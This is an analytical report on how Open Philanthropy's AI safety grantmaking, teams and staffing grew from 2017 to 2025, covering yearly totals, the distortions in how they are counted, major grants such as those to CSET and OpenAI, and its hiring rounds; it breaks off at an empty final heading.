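# Growth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety budgets, teams and staff, 2017–2025

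## How the grants are counted and what the yearly totals show

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco grantmaker that researches causes, looks for people and organizations to fund, and recommends grants to donors. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The causes range from malaria to farm animal welfare, and have included the risks of advanced AI since 2015. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025) quoted his co-founder Holden Karnofsky's 2016 judgment that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

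Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a Stanford University center on philanthropy, that Good Ventures did not hire its own grantmaking staff. She and Moskovitz instead worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, on a separate project whose research other donors could also use. That project finished separating from GiveWell in 2017.

A grant usually starts with a program officer, who finds and investigates possible grants in one area. Once colleagues approve the officer's case, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to a donor, normally Good Ventures, which supplies the money. Staff handled 311 grants across all causes in 2019, with a median of 13 days between recommendation and payment, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. Open Philanthropy then lists each grant in a public database with its recipient, amount, award date and focus area. The AI focus area was called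 "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" until October 2025 and has been called "Navigating Transformative AI" since.

### AI grantmaking by year

No single official series of yearly totals runs from 2017 to 2025. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put AI grants at about $40 million, including one $30 million grant to OpenAI. He gave no AI total in the next three reviews (*Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, the 2019 review, and *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*). Individual grants give a minimum for some of those years. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a page in Open Philanthropy's database, lists a $55 million award to the think tank (CSET) in January 2019 and two more in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million.

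The database entries labeled as AI add up to about $72 million for 2022. The best available figure for 2023 is about $46 million, an outside count by McAleese in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives official totals again for 2024 and 2025, but these cover a broader category made up of technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (another name for capacity building).

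| Year | AI grantmaking | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $40M | AI focus area alone | Karnofsky, 2017 review |
| 2018 | No total reported | CSET's $55M belongs here in the review's accounting | Karnofsky, 2018 review |
| 2019 | No total reported; at least $55M by award date | AI focus area alone | Open Philanthropy, CSET page |
| 2020 | No total reported, and no useful floor | None | Karnofsky, 2020 review |
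| 2021 | No known total; at least $46.9M by award date | AI focus area alone (two CSET grants) | Open Philanthropy, CSET page |
| 2022 | At least about $72M | AI focus area alone | Sum of entries in the grants database |
| 2023 | At least about $46M | Apparently the AI focus area alone | McAleese, from the grants database |
| 2024 | $168M | Technical safety, security and capacity building | Coefficient Giving |
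| 2025 | $351M | Technical safety, security and capacity building | Coefficient Giving |

Giving more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, the only two consecutive years with official figures on the same basis. The increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 is mostly uninterpretable because the 2024 figure includes grants that the 2023 figure leaves out. It is also somewhat unclear what the official figures cover, because Coefficient Giving does not mention AI governance and policy in its description of them and gives no breakdown.

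### What distorts the series

Multi-year grants cause the largest swings in the yearly totals. Open Philanthropy normally records the full amount at the award date, however long the grantee has to spend it. In May 2018, for example, it recorded about $1.2 million for five-year fellowships for seven doctoral students.

CSET shows the same effect on a much larger scale. The $55 million was to launch a new center at Georgetown University that would advise policymakers on security and emerging technology, initially AI, under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy explained the unusual size partly by the long commitment that a new center needs. The database date is January 2019. Karnofsky, however, counted the grant in his 2018 review, and a year later he noted that it was the largest AI recommendation of 2019 but that he had already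 included it. Since neither year has a reported AI total, what can be shown is the grant's contribution to each:

| Treatment of the $55M | 2018 | 2019 | Each year, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award date in the database | $0 | $55M | $0 |
| Annual reviews | $55M | $0 | $0 |
| Spread evenly over five years from 2019 | $0 | $11M | $11M |

Switching between the database date and the review date shifts the apparent change from 2018 to 2019 by $110 million, more than Open Philanthropy is known to have given to AI in any year before 2024. A reader who mixes the two sources could also count the grant twice or miss it. Spreading grants over their terms also changes the totals for later years. CSET's August 2021 grant ran for three years, at about $13 million a year, so an evenly spread series would put roughly $24 million of CSET money in 2022, while the database's $72 million total for that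 year includes none.

Labels are a second problem, because much AI work is funded under capacity building, the grants that bring people into a field and support them. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, a copy of a grant record, shows $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach in AI safety research and governance. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* shows about $1 million to train engineers for technical alignment jobs. Open Philanthropy filed both grants under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so a search for the AI label misses them.

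Adding the whole capacity-building portfolio to the AI safety total overcorrects. In 2022, grants for this work were labelled "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" and also came to about $72 million, so including them would double that year's figure. But they went to student scholarships, rationality camps and a magazine as well as to an AI course provider, BlueDot Impact. The AI share can't be worked out from the labels alone.

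Entries also change after publication. An April 2022 entry for alignment projects, originally about $14.5 million, is now listed at $16.6 million in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, and a small University of Illinois course grant has moved from the community-growth label to the AI label. The total for a given year therefore depends on when it is calculated.

Totals for recent years are too low at first because some grants are published late. In a forum discussion, *Open Philanthopy's allocation by cause area*, a reader noticed that the database held only about $350 million of 2021 grants across all causes, although Open Philanthropy had reported roughly $450 million. The funder replied that most of the gap came from grants it had not yet published, mostly from the last months of the year. It said a few unusual grants accounted for some of the rest, including one that it would publish only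 after a second payment a year later. Grants can remain unpublished for months. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an outside digest from the following summer, found only 184 grants listed for that year in the entire AI fund.

The database leaves out most money from donors other than Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy omits it to avoid taking undue credit for other people's giving or confusing it with Good Ventures grants. The omission mattered little in the early years, when outside donors were a low priority. By 2024 they supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed, and in 2025 they supplied more than $200 million of a total of over $1 billion. These figures cover all causes, and the amount that went to AI is unknown. Berger warned that the database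 was becoming "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organization's work.

### A trend line and its forecast

Despite these problems, people have tried to extrapolate from the database. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Vasco Grilo (2022) converted 107 grants under the AI label to 2020 dollars and fitted a straight line to the annual totals for 2015–2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year and accounted for about 40% of the variation in the annual totals (R² ≈ 0.4).

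Seven data points are weak evidence of a trend. The slope of $9.3 million a year has a standard error of $4.9 million, so its 90% interval runs from slightly below zero to about $19 million. The p-value of 0.114 is the chance of seeing a slope at least this far from zero if there were no trend, so it doesn't support Grilo's reading of it as roughly 90% confidence that giving had grown.

The slope also depends heavily on CSET. In a linear fit, a year affects the slope more the further it lies from the middle of the period, here 2018. Moving the $55 million from 2019 to 2018, as Karnofsky's accounting would, cuts the fitted growth by about $2 million a year. Each dollar of the two CSET grants in 2021 raises the slope three times as much as a dollar in 2019. If Grilo's data included those two grants, CSET accounts for about $7 million of the $9.3 million slope.

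Grilo forecast $105 million for 2025. The fit used 2020 dollars, but the forecast includes assumed inflation of 1.75% a year, so it is about $96 million in 2020 dollars. The forecast for 2030 confirms this, since five more years of growth bring $96 million to $143 million, and ten years of inflation bring that to Grilo's figure of $170 million. US prices actually rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the 2025 forecast is roughly $120 million in 2025 dollars.

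The official figure of $351 million is nearly three times the forecast, though it includes capacity building, which Grilo's data did not. Even technical safety alone, at $157 million in 2025, exceeded the forecast for the whole AI focus area. The July 2022 community estimate for 2025 on the prediction site Metaculus was further off, at $70.4 million.

### Checking the totals in circulation

Secondary sites often cite two outside totals, about $46 million for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. Both come from McAleese, who added up database entries. A rough check supports the 2023 figure. Grilo's fitted line implies a total of about $215 million for 2015–2021, since a fitted line always runs through the average of its data. Adding $72 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 gives $333 million, close to McAleese's own running total of about $336 million for AI safety. The periods and price adjustments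 do not match exactly, but the agreement suggests that he counted only the AI focus area and added it up correctly. The database may still have been incomplete, so $46 million is best treated as a minimum.

The 2024 figure is not a reliable measure of the year's AI giving, because McAleese compiled it in January 2025, when many grants from late 2024 were probably still unpublished. Coefficient Giving later put technical safety alone at $46 million for 2024, which would leave less than $18 million of McAleese's figure for governance and everything else under the AI label. The official total on the broader basis is $168 million. The $46 million for technical safety in 2024 is separate from the $46 million for all listed AI grants in 2023.

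The outside estimate for 2025 is too high rather than too low. The *AI safety funder bulletin* added up public grants from the AI fund and from a second fund for global catastrophic risks to get $400 million, compared with the official $351 million. The second fund also covers risks other than AI, which may explain why the estimate is higher even though it leaves out grants that were not public.

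### Headcounts

Staff numbers are even harder to attribute to AI, because the published headcounts cover the whole organization, including people who work on malaria, animal welfare, communications and operations. Karnofsky reported over 40 people in the 2019 review, and Berger described growth from just over 100 to nearly 150 during 2024. Dividing AI grants by these headcounts would badly understate how much each AI grantmaker handles.

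The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an outside source, made the one recent attempt to count AI safety staff separately. It put the total staff at about 180 people in 2026 and judged that around 30 of the 70 who work on grants focus on AI safety. Including a share of operations, communications and partnerships staff raised its AI safety count from around 30 to 70. The bulletin describes its numbers as often best guesses.

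## 2017–2021: large grants made by a small staff

In 2017 Daniel Dewey was Open Philanthropy's only program officer dedicated to AI. Karnofsky's breakdown divides that year's roughly $40 million in AI grants into $30 million for OpenAI, $6.5 million for three technical research grants, and roughly $3.5 million for all other grants. The research grants went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and to two university groups, Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's lab at Stanford.

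### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI research. The grant provided $10 million a year for three years. It also began a partnership in which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money.

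Open Philanthropy justified such a large grant partly by the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. If it did, Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI also had enough other income that the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership.

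Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critique by Hoffman (2017), counted the grant to OpenAI as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI gained mainly social approval from the grant, since the money mattered little to OpenAI.

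A total made up mostly of one such grant is a poor measure of how much grantmaking the staff could handle. If OpenAI's $30 million were spread over three years, the 2017 total would fall to about $20 million. The OpenAI partnership depended on Karnofsky, then executive director, who planned to visit about once a week. Senior staff also did some of the technical grantmaking. Nick Beckstead, who also handled grants to the effective altruism movement, investigated the $3.75 million MIRI grant, which was more than half of the $6.5 million.

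Dewey's own approach took a lot of time per grant. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) described long conversations with professors and students about their research, sometimes supported by small planning grants. He thought this approach was necessary because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to explain. For technical research, he could look for people in university machine learning departments, but he saw no obvious equivalent for work on how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. He admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field."

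### Why budgets stayed level

Open Philanthropy did not plan to grow quickly. In the 2017 review, Karnofsky expected it to keep giving roughly $100 million or more a year, perhaps for several more years, excluding grants to GiveWell's recommended charities. A year later, he reported a decision to "err on the side of holding more money in reserve" until the organization had clearer views on its priorities.

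Even so, leadership considered AI important. Open Philanthropy divided its causes into "near-termist" ones, such as global health, and "long-termist" ones, such as AI, which aim to improve the distant future. Karnofsky tentatively expected to give large amounts to long-termist work, but thought it was less ready to absorb money. One reason to limit growth in near-termist budgets was to save money for later long-termist grants. In the 2019 review, Karnofsky still thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would go to long-termist causes.

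The policy applied to total giving, so a single award, such as the one that launched CSET, could still raise or lower AI grants by tens of millions of dollars. Total giving, including to GiveWell's charities, stayed at roughly $200 million a year through 2020 and then passed $400 million in 2021. Support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million that year, according to Karnofsky and Berger in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. That rise could account for nearly all of the increase in total giving.

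### Worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy started a research effort called "worldview investigations" in 2019 to clarify its priorities, initially led by Beckstead. Its staff were to examine debatable beliefs that strongly affected where the money went, set out the arguments on each side and invite criticism. Karnofsky's example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups on one or two such beliefs by 2020.

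The work proved harder than expected. Most questions crossed several academic fields, so a researcher had to learn the literature of each without becoming an expert in any. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk, but as its estimates of the time needed grew, it kept only the question of whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. In early 2020 the team had three unfinished reports and one new hire, Tom Davidson, and Karnofsky called the work "a very hard area to hire for."

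By early 2021 the team had published three reports on that question, which Karnofsky listed in the 2020 review:

- Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain.
- Ajeya Cotra released a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive.
- Davidson forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly anything a human can.

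David Roodman also published a model of past and future economic growth. Later in 2021, Davidson assessed whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, and Carlsmith wrote a draft report on the danger of AI systems that seek power.

The period of level budgets ended soon afterwards. Compared with 2021, Karnofsky and Berger aimed to double total giving in 2022 and triple it by 2025. These targets covered every cause, and they did not present them as a result of the AI research.

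### Hiring

Open Philanthropy made hiring a major priority in 2018, but more for research and operations than for AI grantmaking. It advertised jobs for generalist research analysts in February and had hired five people by December. Luke Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a process with a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month paid trial in person.

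Muehlhauser did not say how many people applied, but more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the organization's aims. Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to the trial, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, plus one applicant who did so well on the work tests that no trial was needed.

Existing contacts mattered much more for recruiting than cold outreach. Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had heard about the jobs through several sources in Open Philanthropy's networks, and none came from cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought 26% might not have applied without personal encouragement.

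Muehlhauser's main lesson was that strong applicants were plentiful, but Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing them and putting them to work. The hiring committee usually needed about two months of the trial to judge who would fit. Much of the work was new, so staff had no finished examples to show the trialists and struggled to explain the criteria for judging them. The trial was also more stressful than the organizers had realized. Muehlhauser expected that good training materials could take years to complete, and Open Philanthropy decided not to repeat a trial of that size soon.

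This is good evidence that a shortage of applicants did not keep the research staff small. It is weaker evidence about AI grantmaking, because the jobs were for generalists and nearly everyone in the trial spent much of it evaluating the farm animal welfare program.

Few of the people hired in these years worked on AI grants. *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine 2019) introduced 13 people, and only Catherine Olsson joined the AI program. She started in January 2019 as a senior program associate, after working as a research engineer at Google Brain and OpenAI. Two of the four research analysts in the announcement, Carlsmith and Kathleen Finlinson, were studying the pace of AI progress.

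Open Philanthropy had over 40 staff by early 2020, and Karnofsky again did not plan to make hiring a major focus that year. Nine more people had joined by the next review, including Asya Bergal and Eli Rose, who both later worked on capacity building. Bergal first spent half her time on technical AI grants. Ajeya Cotra recalled in *New roles on my team* (2023) that by about 2020 or 2021, Beckstead ran the technical program and managed Dewey, Olsson and Bergal. The program therefore had the equivalent of at most three and a half full-time staff.

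### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship funded doctoral students in machine learning. Dewey had announced the plan for it in his 2017 talk, and he investigated the first grant himself. For the 2018 class, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records seven fellows from more than 180 applicants (under 4%), at an estimated cost of $1.245 million over five years, or about $36,000 per fellow per year.

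The fellowship combined technical research with what Open Philanthropy later called capacity building. Open Philanthropy looked for strong students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI central to their research, and did not require them to work on a set list of safety problems. It planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year, and hoped they would form a community and work out for themselves which research was most valuable.

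This took much more staff time per dollar than the OpenAI grant. Olsson, for example, spent part of her first months interviewing applicants. According to the amounts Open Philanthropy lists, all five classes from 2018 to 2022 cost about $8.7 million in total, less than a third of the OpenAI grant.

### Early governance grants and the CSET renewal

Muehlhauser, who had run the 2018 hiring round, also became the main public voice on AI governance grants. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), he explained why it was hard to know what to fund. For example, tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or might increase them by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty," or doubt about whether reaching a goal would help or harm.

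Muehlhauser showed with a simple calculation why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose that 20 percentage points of that 60% are instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units

The cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm. Open Philanthropy was willing to have many grants achieve nothing in return for a few large successes, but a risk of harm could make a grant fall short of the funder's standard. It therefore favored training for people entering the field, advice to governments, and research into which goals were worth pursuing.

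Muehlhauser also listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance, with a rough guess at the share of each that supported governance work. Counting the entries by year gives:

| Year | Grants listed | More than 90% for governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

The amount of money granted did not follow the number of grants. Only two grants are dated 2019, but one was the $55 million that launched CSET. In 2020 there were 17, many of them for specific projects at think tanks and universities. Muehlhauser wrote that annual spending depended on available staff time and especially on which opportunities staff found. The list also includes the OpenAI grant, with 35% to 90% of it assigned to governance, so it was not solely a technical safety grant.

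In 2021 a single grant again dominated. Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million over three years to renew its support for CSET, with Muehlhauser as the grant investigator. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the same amount and dates the award to August 2021. An article on CSET's website put what appears to be the same grant at $42 million. Both figures are consistent with the article's total of over $100 million in funding for the center. The database figure of $38.92 million is better for comparing grants because it comes from the same records as the others.

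The renewal was at most about 65% of AI grantmaking in 2021. There is no official AI total for that year, but the known grants add up to about $60 million. Besides the renewal, CSET also received $8 million in January, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley* shows a grant of nearly $12 million to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The $60 million also includes that year's $1 million fellowship class and a small grant to Dewey. Karnofsky and Berger mention other major AI grants in 2021, including one to Redwood Research, an AI alignment organization, and one to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the renewal's true share was lower.

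### Departures and the 2021 call for proposals

The technical team broke up in 2021, when Dewey, Olsson and Beckstead all left Open Philanthropy, according to Cotra. Dewey had probably left by about May. He was still the investigator for the fellowship class of April 2021, but the next month Open Philanthropy awarded him $175,000 for his own alignment project, with Beckstead as investigator, and it describes him on the grant's page as its former program officer. Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2021, according to EA Forum's *Nick Beckstead*.

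Karnofsky personally took over the larger technical grants, such as the one to Redwood Research, while Bergal handled smaller ones and the fellowship. Karnofsky had also been co-chief executive with Berger since June 2021 and oversaw all long-termist grantmaking.

Cotra estimated technical safety grants at around $25 million in 2022, considerably more than in the several years before, even though staff losses had left fewer people to work on them. The increase over 2021 may have been smaller than the increase over earlier years, because the Berkeley grant alone was nearly half the 2022 estimate.

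Bergal also took over a request for proposals that Beckstead had started, a public call for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. It was a departure from Dewey's method of getting to know each professor first. A draft, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, invited anyone in universities, companies or independent work to apply for up to $750,000 over as long as two years. It named four subjects:

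- measuring and forecasting risks from AI systems
- improving the human feedback used to train them
- interpretability, or understanding how neural networks work internally
- making AI systems truthful and honest

The call drew directly on the worldview investigations. In the draft, Beckstead and Bergal cited Cotra's and Davidson's reports for the view that AI could plausibly do most productive work later this century. They also cited Carlsmith's draft on the danger of powerful AI systems with undesirable goals.

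The resulting awards totaled $14.46 million in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists 24 recipients, an average of about $600,000 each if the list is complete. One of them, Ruth Fong of Princeton, had been in the first fellowship class. If Cotra's estimate of $25 million for technical safety giving in 2022 includes these awards, they made up more than half of that year's total.

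## 2022–2024: three teams, a large hiring round and slow technical spending

Karnofsky and Berger planned to increase Open Philanthropy's giving from the roughly $400 million recommended in 2021 to over $800 million in 2022 and about $1.2 billion by 2025. They also planned to hire more than 30 people in 2022 and more than 100 within four years. Open Philanthropy kept to the hiring plan but gave up the giving targets within about a year.

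### The fall in assets and the collapse of FTX

Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022, a record but about $150 million below its target. It had changed its plans halfway through the year because the stock market was falling. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets had lost almost half their value during 2022, and that it no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025. Much of the loss came from Moskovitz's remaining shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company.

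Open Philanthropy made this first cut to its funding for GiveWell's recommended charities, not to AI grants. It had tentatively planned to give the charities $500 million and gave $350 million, a reduction about as large as the whole shortfall. Long-termist grantmaking grew significantly that year.

Berger explained the difference in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). Open Philanthropy sets a "bar", the minimum amount of good it will accept per dollar. Global health grants cluster around their bar, so raising it slightly rules out many of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in estimated value, so a small change in the bar affects fewer of them.

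The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 affected AI grants more directly. FTX's charitable arm had set up the Future Fund, which quickly became a major funder of work on AI and pandemic risks and supported some of the same organizations as Open Philanthropy. After the collapse, many of the fund's grantees needed other funding.

Karnofsky responded that month by pausing most new long-termist commitments, including those for AI, biosecurity and community growth. He expected the pause to last about a month. Open Philanthropy still honored existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones that seemed very likely to meet a higher bar. Application forms stayed open, but staff stopped evaluating most submissions.

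### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

The pause ended in early 2023, once grantmakers had new guidance. To write that guidance, staff roughly ranked nearly all the long-termist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-related funders. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, since a project's first $1 million may do much more good than its second.

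They then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its long-termist capital had to last 20 to 50 years. For this estimate, they guessed that long-termist work would receive 30% to 50% of the total capital. Finally, they divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with the yearly budget.

| Tier | New guidance | Share of the previous 18 months' long-termist grant money |
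|---|---|---|
| 4 or better | Fund | About 40% |
| 5 | Fund under some conditions, such as a quick investigation | About 30% |
| Below 5 | Do not fund | About 30% |

Karnofsky's best guess was that about 55% of the money would have qualified under the new bar. He said the exercise was messy and relied on intuition. In principle he would have preferred to estimate the value per dollar of every present and future grant, but earlier attempts had not produced recommendations he trusted enough to follow.

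Many good projects had lost their other funder, so a higher bar did not necessarily mean less spending. Karnofsky expected long-termist giving to stay level or rise. Under the guidance, spending could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years.

A longer review in 2023 covered how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Without it, expected future funding for catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of funding grows with its logarithm, so halving total funding doubles the value of the next dollar.

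After the review, Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar and aimed to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, provided that enough grants met it. Berger estimated that the pool of such grants had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in less than two years. But he saw early signs that this growth was slowing, and catastrophic-risk giving had not yet increased much in 2023.

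### The three teams in 2023

Open Philanthropy renamed its Longtermism division Global Catastrophic Risks in 2023, partly because it thought AI and pandemics could also threaten people alive today. Two of the division's teams shared the AI focus area, while the capacity-building team covered AI and other risks. The table combines staff numbers from Cotra's *New roles on my team* with Open Philanthropy's job descriptions from the same hiring round.

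| Team | Lead | Staff in October 2023 | What it funded | Scale of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | Ajeya Cotra | 2 | Research to understand and reduce catastrophic risks from AI systems | About $25M in 2022 and a similar amount by October 2023 |
| AI governance and policy | Luke Muehlhauser | 5 | Research on governing AI, and efforts to get governments and companies to use it | Aimed for over $100M a year |
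| Capacity building | Claire Zabel | 8 | Courses, student groups, career changes and community organizations | Over $100M in 2022 |

The governance figure is a goal, not a record of spending, and it was higher than the known database totals for the entire AI focus area in 2022 and 2023. The capacity-building figure is a reported total, also well above the database total under that team's old label.

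Cotra had only recently taken over technical grants. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy until October 2022, when she began making grants. Soon she was spending all her time on organizations that had lost FTX funding, and she began running a more normal program in late January 2023. Until Max Nadeau joined that October, she was the only person working mainly on technical grants.

She had closed most of the program's older projects and was choosing new priorities almost from scratch. Her team had not had time to open application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety. She thought her team knew its field considerably less well than the capacity-building and biosecurity teams knew theirs.

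### Karnofsky's move into AI work and departure

Karnofsky began a leave of absence on March 8, 2023, to work directly on AI safety, and Berger ran Open Philanthropy alone. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky said he would start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or deploy systems that evaluations showed to be too dangerous. In July, he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) that the leadership change was permanent.

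Karnofsky returned as director of AI strategy without his old authority over grants. By October 2023, the AI teams no longer reported to him and he did not approve their grants, according to *AMA*, an online Q&A with Open Philanthropy staff.

Karnofsky left on April 29, 2024, to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, but stayed on Open Philanthropy's board. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that people were still unsure whether he influenced funding decisions, which was a particular problem because he was married to Daniela Amodei, president of the major AI company Anthropic. In his farewell, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024), Berger credited him with leading the organization to give catastrophic risks much more weight than it had at first.

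Howie Lempel, an early employee who returned after seven years away, took over the catastrophic-risk teams as interim managing director. Berger admitted that he had almost missed the chance to hire Lempel, and that he only found out Lempel might be available because Muehlhauser told him. Tuna and Moskovitz also became more involved, weighing in on some decisions that staff had recently made alone.

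### The 2023 hiring round

Open Philanthropy opened a joint hiring round for its catastrophic-risk teams on September 29, 2023. *AMA* lists 22 roles: four in technical safety, three in AI governance, five in capacity building and ten across biosecurity and research on new priorities. Candidates could apply for several roles with one form. Open Philanthropy later moved the deadline from November 9 to November 27.

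Open Philanthropy was hiring because its grantmakers were short of time. They had turned down promising opportunities they could not investigate, and the organization thought it was probably allocating tens of millions of dollars less well than it could with more staff time. Public interest in AI had grown sharply since ChatGPT's release, bringing in still more proposals. Cotra estimated that with more people, her team could easily double its grantmaking of roughly $25 million a year, or increase it further.

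According to the job descriptions, Open Philanthropy expected a new specialist in US policy advocacy to direct $10 million to $30 million in the first year. After the first year, a capacity-building associate could expect to be largely responsible for more than $10 million in grants annually, or for other work of similar value.

Berger later reported that catastrophic-risk grantmaking rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of program staff only doubled, so the money per person rose about three and a half times. The 2019 figure probably excludes the $55 million CSET grant, as Karnofsky's annual reviews did. If it included the grant, a sevenfold rise would require at least $385 million in 2022, but only about $300 million of that year's total was left after GiveWell's share. Including the grant would reduce the growth to roughly threefold at most, so grants may still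 have grown faster than staff, but by much less than Berger's figures suggest.

#### Why hiring came so late

Muehlhauser had led governance grantmaking since about 2019, but he was unsure of the program's strategy for several years and worried about hiring people into jobs that might disappear when the strategy changed. In *AMA* he called waiting to hire a mistake and wished he had started expanding the team by 2021 at the latest. By 2022 he had far more work than he could do, and private searches then brought in Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell.

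Dewey and Olsson had left the technical team in 2021, and they were hard to replace because few technical people wanted to make grants instead of doing research. Cotra recruited Nadeau privately before the public hiring round.

Pay may also have discouraged applicants. Open Philanthropy normally aimed to pay at the 75th percentile in a survey of large foundations. But many technical candidates could earn more at nonprofit research groups, and Open Philanthropy could not match AI companies' pay. During the round, it raised the advertised pay for some technical roles to between about $149,000 and $189,000 in the San Francisco area.

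In late October the technical team had about 50 applicants and the governance team about 100, although many people usually apply just before a deadline. Eli Rose of the capacity-building team said that in his earlier hiring rounds, losing the top one to three candidates would often have meant hiring nobody. He suspected that Open Philanthropy's standards had been somewhat too high, which would make the shortage of grantmakers partly its own choice.

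#### Results and total staff

In March 2024 Berger expected the round to produce 10 to 15 hires across several roles, but he did not name them or say how many would work on AI. The four AI grantmakers named above all came from the earlier private searches. Berger worried that new hires would be too junior. Until January 2024, the four most senior program leaders for catastrophic risks had all been at Open Philanthropy for at least five years, and three of them for at least eight.

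The organization as a whole grew quickly:

| Period | Change in staff, all causes |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 hires, nearly doubling the staff |
| January to September 2023 | More than 30 hires |
| March 2024 | About 110 people |
| End of 2024 | Nearly 150 people |

Open Philanthropy therefore probably passed its target of 100 hires about a year early.

### Technical grants in 2024

Berger first put technical safety giving in 2024 at roughly $50 million. Coefficient Giving later put it at $46 million, just over a quarter of its broader $168 million total for the year.

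After a public call for proposals in late 2023, Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million for better benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little help. The benchmarks test what agents can do, including whether they could help carry out cyberattacks or create pandemics. A second call asked for research on the real-world effects of language models. Both calls were a response to what Open Philanthropy (2024) called "surprisingly rapid progress" in those models.

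Cotra's forecast that technical giving could double was therefore about right, but nearly all the growth came from grants for benchmarks. Other technical grants totaled between $21 million and $25 million, no more than her estimate for all technical grants in 2022. Spending in 2022 had also depended on one call for proposals, the alignment call begun in 2021. A small team could increase spending quickly by inviting many applications on one subject, but this did little to expand its other work.

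#### An outside analysis and Max Nadeau's reply

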